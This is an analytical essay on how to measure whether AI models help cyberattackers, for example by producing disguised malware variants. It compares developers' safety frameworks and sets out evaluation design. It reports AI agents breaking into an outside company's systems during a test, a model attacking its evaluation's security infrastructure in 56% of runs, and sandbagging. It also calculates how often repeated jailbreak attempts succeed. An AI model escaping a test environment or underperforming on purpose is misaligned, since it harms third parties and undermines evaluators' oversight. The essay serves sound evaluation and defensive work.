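Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has a single cyber threshold. A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a baseline without generative AI.

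Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold in its main table, which covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. Anthropic covers cyber offense in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts models into capability tiers. An undated report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes all three developers, lists another definition for Anthropic, probably from an earlier version of its policy. That definition covers models that can greatly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, and its examples include "developing complex malware" and intrusions that are hard to detect.

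OpenAI defines thresholds by what a model can do, while Google defines them by how much harm a model adds. The Frontier Model Forum points out that abilities are easier to measure than risk but are a less direct guide to it. It also found that developers call uplift "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without agreeing on what these words mean.

Variation alone could hardly make a model "Critical", because a thousand variants of one program involve no new flaw and no new plan of attack. It could make a model "High" only if disguising files were the bottleneck to scaling attacks, and crypters had made that easy long before language models. Anthropic's older definition mentions malware and detection, but as parts of sophisticated attacks.

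Producing malware variants could most easily count under Google's threshold, which covers any ability that adds enough expected harm. But the added harm would have to be very large. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose Google used a similar standard and better variants raised the damage from all cyberattacks by 5%. Cyberattacks would already have to cause $4 trillion in damage for the increase to reach $200 billion.

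OpenAI also has a useful test for deciding which types of risk to track. The harm must be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not have caused it at that scale and for that cost with the tools of about 2021. By then, criminals could already buy a unique file for each victim, so a model's variants would pass only if they were much cheaper or let people cause severe harm that they could not have caused with a crypter.

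OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) bases its case for "Critical" on Astra's ability to find and exploit flaws, including previously unknown ones in a well-protected browser and operating system. The number of different-looking files Astra could produce was not part of that case.

### Five questions for an evaluator

To find out whether a model's disguises give attackers an operational advantage, an evaluator can ask five questions, beginning with the cheapest to answer.

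| Question | Measure | Comparison group | Common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the output work? | Share of outputs that do the intended job; cost of each working one | The original program, or one a person wrote for the same job | Counting distinct files, including broken ones |
| Does it beat existing tools at equal cost? | Success rate for the same money and working hours | Crypters and other tools attackers already use | Comparing it with an old file that has no disguise |
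| Does the gain survive behavioral detection and human responders? | Share of attacks that reach their goal before anyone stops them | The same attack with existing tools, against the same defenders | Treating one scan result as proof of evasion |
| Does it last after defenders see samples? | Time and money defenders need to restore detection, and attackers need to escape it again | Existing tools whose output defenders have also studied | Retesting against defenders who never received the samples |
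| Does it change the success, speed or cost of a whole operation, and for which attackers? | Success rate, time and cost per success | Attackers of the same skill without the model | Averaging over all attackers and targets |

### Working output and a fair comparison

Suppose a model writes 1,000 variants for $100 and 5% of them work. Each working variant costs $2 rather than 10 cents, and the attacker also has to identify the 50 that work. An evaluation should calculate diversity scores and detection rates for only those 50.

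The evaluator also has to decide how to count repeated attempts. The Gemini model that Rodriguez and colleagues tested solved 24% of the challenges at least once but succeeded in 16% of its 1,270 attempts. The 24% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can retry in private, while the 16% figure is closer to what an attacker can expect from a single attempt inside a victim's network, where a failure may raise an alarm.

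A model can also score well without having the ability being tested if it saw the answers during training. Astra scored 100% on a public exploit-writing test, but OpenAI was concerned that the test material had been in the training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently.

Some models cheat on hacking evaluations by attacking systems outside the task. During one evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into an outside company's systems. OpenAI then gave models extremely hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. An evaluator should not count a task as solved if the model got the answer this way, but should report the behavior, because breaking out of a test may be more dangerous than solving the task.

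Even a disguise that works may add little to what attackers already have. The agents in *BypassGym* got past security products in 79% of runs. If a crypter would have succeeded 70% of the time (an invented figure), the model's uplift would be 9 percentage points. An evaluator would need more than 350 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. That many runs is practical with automated agents but rarely with human participants.

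For a fair comparison, both groups need the same budget, including the time of any expert who repairs the code. The group without the model should be able to use search engines and published tools, as a real attacker would.

Evaluators also choose whether the baseline includes older AI models. Google measures uplift against a baseline without generative AI, but it may also consider what other public models can do when deciding whether a release is safe enough. The results of these two comparisons can differ greatly. If each of ten successive models raises attackers' success by 10% over the one before, no single release looks alarming, but together they multiply success by about 2.6.

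An evaluation should therefore report both figures. Anthropic makes a related promise to acknowledge when a model poses a large absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

### Defenders who respond

A scan result alone cannot show how much a disguise helps an attacker, because other defenses may still stop the attack. Suppose a model's variant raises the chance of passing a signature scanner from 50% to 90%, and behavioral detection then misses one attack in ten, whatever the file looks like. The attacker's overall chance of success rises from 5% to 9%, which is nearly double but a gain of only 4 points, compared with 40 at the scanner. If malware disguised with a crypter would also have passed the scanner 90% of the time, the model has not improved the attacker's chances.

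Recording only whether defenders detected an attack can hide a real advantage, because timing matters too. Suppose an intruder needs three hours to copy a company's files, and an analyst cuts off the infected computer one hour after an alert. With an ordinary crypter, the alert comes after one hour, and the analyst stops the intruder after two. With the model's disguise, the alert comes after two and a half hours, so the analyst cuts off the computer half an hour after the copying has finished. Both attacks would be recorded as detected, even though the second succeeded.

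The evaluator must also run harmless programs through the same defenses. Otherwise a product that blocked nearly everything would look excellent, even though no company could use it. The products should have the same settings in every comparison, since stricter settings catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms.

To find out whether an advantage lasts, the evaluator has to give defenders some of the variants. For example, security researchers could study half of the variants for two days, then test their new detection on the other half and on harmless files. Hortea and colleagues tested their signatures on the same copies they had used to choose them, and splitting the variants would avoid that weakness. The attacker would get the same two days to make new variants, and the evaluator could record the resources each side used in each round.

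Nachenberg's 1997 comparison of attackers' and defenders' effort was a rough version of this measure, but the balance could now be quite different. If a security company spends $600 to restore detection and an attacker spends $20 to escape it again, constant variation may be worthwhile for the attacker even though no variant lasts long. But the company's $600 may protect millions of customers at once.

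### The whole operation and the people behind it

The last test follows an attack from choosing a target to getting money or information, and compares the cost per success with and without the model. Evaluators should report the results separately for each kind of attacker. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 0% to 20% and leaves experts' at 60%. In a group with equal numbers of each, the average rises by 10 percentage points, from 30% to 40%, although novices gained 20 points and experts gained none.

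According to the Frontier Model Forum, most developers' thresholds concern novices. Developers generally do not discuss how skilled, well-funded groups might use AI, although these groups could do the most harm. Developers also have not settled how to compare a small gain for thousands of novices with a large gain for one skilled group. Evaluations should report results separately for novices and skilled groups, and for well and poorly defended targets.

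Asking the questions in order saves money because most weak claims about disguise fail at the first or second question. But a model whose disguises fail may still be dangerous. If a model can carry out attacks by itself, as GPT-6 Astra did on the Zero Energy network, an evaluator should test it on whole operations even if its disguises are poor.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also recommend that researchers estimate adoption and impact before building any test. Evaluators could do this on paper with the cost formula, which could save even more effort. But they might rule out an ability because attackers don't use it yet, so a small test is better than none when the estimate is low.

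### Three published cases

The small model that outscored Claude on diversity fails at the first question because most of its programs did not work. PROMPTFLUX also fails there because its author had switched off the self-rewriting. The RAND retest by Sperisen and colleagues measured whether an agent could complete attacks and did not study disguise.

| Case | What it establishes | What it leaves unknown |
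|---|---|---|
| Small model with high diversity scores | Faulty code can score as more diverse than working code | Whether the few working outputs would beat a packer or get past any security product; how larger open-weight models would do |
| PROMPTFLUX | Somebody tried to build malware that rewrites itself with a hosted model | Whether the rewritten copies would work or evade anything; whether anyone else has finished such a program |
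| RAND retest | An agent can complete whole practice attacks quickly and cheaply with almost no expert guidance | How much it helps actual novices; whether it would succeed against active defenders; what a real attack would earn |

PROMPTFLUX is the only one of the three that came from outside a laboratory, but it provides the least evidence about what AI can do. Because the program is unfinished, it shows what its author wanted but gives little indication of whether a more capable author with a newer model would fail too.

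The retest is the most important of the three for judging risk, although it involved no unusual malware or new-looking files. It also has the most obvious next step, which is to give novices the same agent, give a second group the best tools without AI, and put defenders on the network.

### Paying for defenders and allowing for their skill

Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders despite the expense, which is probably manageable. Paying two analysts $60 an hour each for the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would cost about $1,850, or about $44,000 for 24 runs. Building the network may cost more, since Zero Energy took five months to build, but evaluators can reuse it.

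Evaluators can also assign analysts only to the attacks that get past automatic defenses. If security software stops 20 of the 24 runs, analysts need to watch only four. The evaluators would still have to check that the software's decisions were realistic, because companies often turn off automatic blocking to avoid interruptions.

Differences in defenders' skill are a problem mainly when attackers with AI face different defenders from attackers without it. Suppose a strong team stops 90% of attacks and a weak team stops 50%, whether or not the attacker has AI. If the attackers with AI faced the weak team and the others faced the strong one, their success rates would be 50% and 10%. The evaluator would find 40 percentage points of uplift even though AI made no difference. Having every team face both groups of attackers removes this error.

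The defending teams should not know whether an attack comes from the AI, and half of them should face the AI attacks first, because defenders learn as they go. Each team's results are also worth publishing, because a model that defeats only weak teams is still dangerous to the many organizations whose defenders are no better.

### Evidence that arrives late

Reports of real attacks come too late to help decide whether a model is safe to release. They may also be out of date when they are published, as the customer records in Unit 42's study of AI-enabled malware were. Google therefore sets "alert thresholds" for its tests, which are meant to show when a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment.

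Field evidence is more useful as a later check on those tests. Before a release, the evaluator can write down what should happen if the laboratory result matters. For example, if easily produced variants help criminals get files past scanners, investigators should find more intrusions that began with a malicious attachment. A rise could have other causes, and the lack of one could mean only that attackers had not yet adopted the tool. But recording the prediction first prevents people from choosing whichever trend fits their view.

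Lukošiūtė and Swanda want AI researchers to work more closely with security companies, which have much of this data. The need will grow as open-weight models improve, because developers can't see what people do with a model that runs on someone else's computer.

### Abilities that refusals hide

A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. In Lukošiūtė and Swanda's study, the three models that answered at least 90% of the neutral questions complied with only 8 to 34% of the openly criminal requests in another test. An evaluator who used only the criminal requests would have measured the models' willingness to comply and learned little about their ability.

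Developers can test a version of the model without safeguards, as AISI did with the OpenAI models, then test the public version to see how much of the model's ability users can reach.

Refusal rates also need careful reading. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer:

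chance of at least one answer = 1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts suspicious ones. Still, it shows why the share of attackers who eventually get help is a better measure than the share of requests the model refuses.

A model might deliberately do worse in a test than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI says it would then look for a test that overcomes the problem, or else assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability. The same caution makes sense when a test gives a model too little time or money, because a low score under those conditions is weak evidence of what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

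### Controlled tests and limited disclosure

The tests can cause harm, as the break-in by OpenAI's agents showed. A safe evaluation needs a network with no route to outside systems, a person who can stop the run, and a check before the model starts that the isolation works. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to add isolation and monitoring.

Publishing the results carries a different risk, because criminals could use a detailed account of which disguise defeated which product. Most of what readers need to judge an evaluation is much less sensitive: the question, the comparison groups, the number of runs, the success rates with their margins of error, the costs, and how skilled the defenders were. The evaluator can leave out the malicious files, the instructions to the model, the methods that worked, and the names of the products that failed.

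The companies that make those products should receive the missing details privately, with time to respond before publication. Astra found two unknown flaws during testing, which OpenAI was similarly reporting to the software's maintainers. In evasion tests, sharing samples also lets an evaluator learn whether the advantage lasts.

Governments may need more information than the public does. Google aims to tell the appropriate authorities if a model reaches one of its critical levels and poses a material risk to public safety that Google has not reduced. It may share how it tested the model, the results, and its plans for reducing the risk. The commitment is limited because Google decides whether the risk is material.

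Keeping the tasks secret can also protect the test, because later models may learn the answers in training once the tasks are public. But a developer that owns the model, the test and the unpublished results can easily present the results favorably, and outsiders cannot check them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda published their questions in full, arguing that companies had already described similar uses. That is a reasonable basis for publishing everyday technical questions, but not for publishing working malware.

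Independent reviewers who can see the withheld material are a partial solution. Anthropic promises to mark every redaction in the public version of its risk reports and aims to give a brief reason for each. When it uses outside reviewers, they see nearly everything, may publish their disagreements, and say whether the redactions were justified. They must have no financial interest in the company.

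However, Anthropic requires this full review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has passed its threshold for automated AI research, so a heavily redacted cyber result alone would not require one. A reviewer checking a claim about evasion would also need access to the malicious files and the defended network, because the written results cannot show whether the variants worked or whether the crypter in the comparison group was good.
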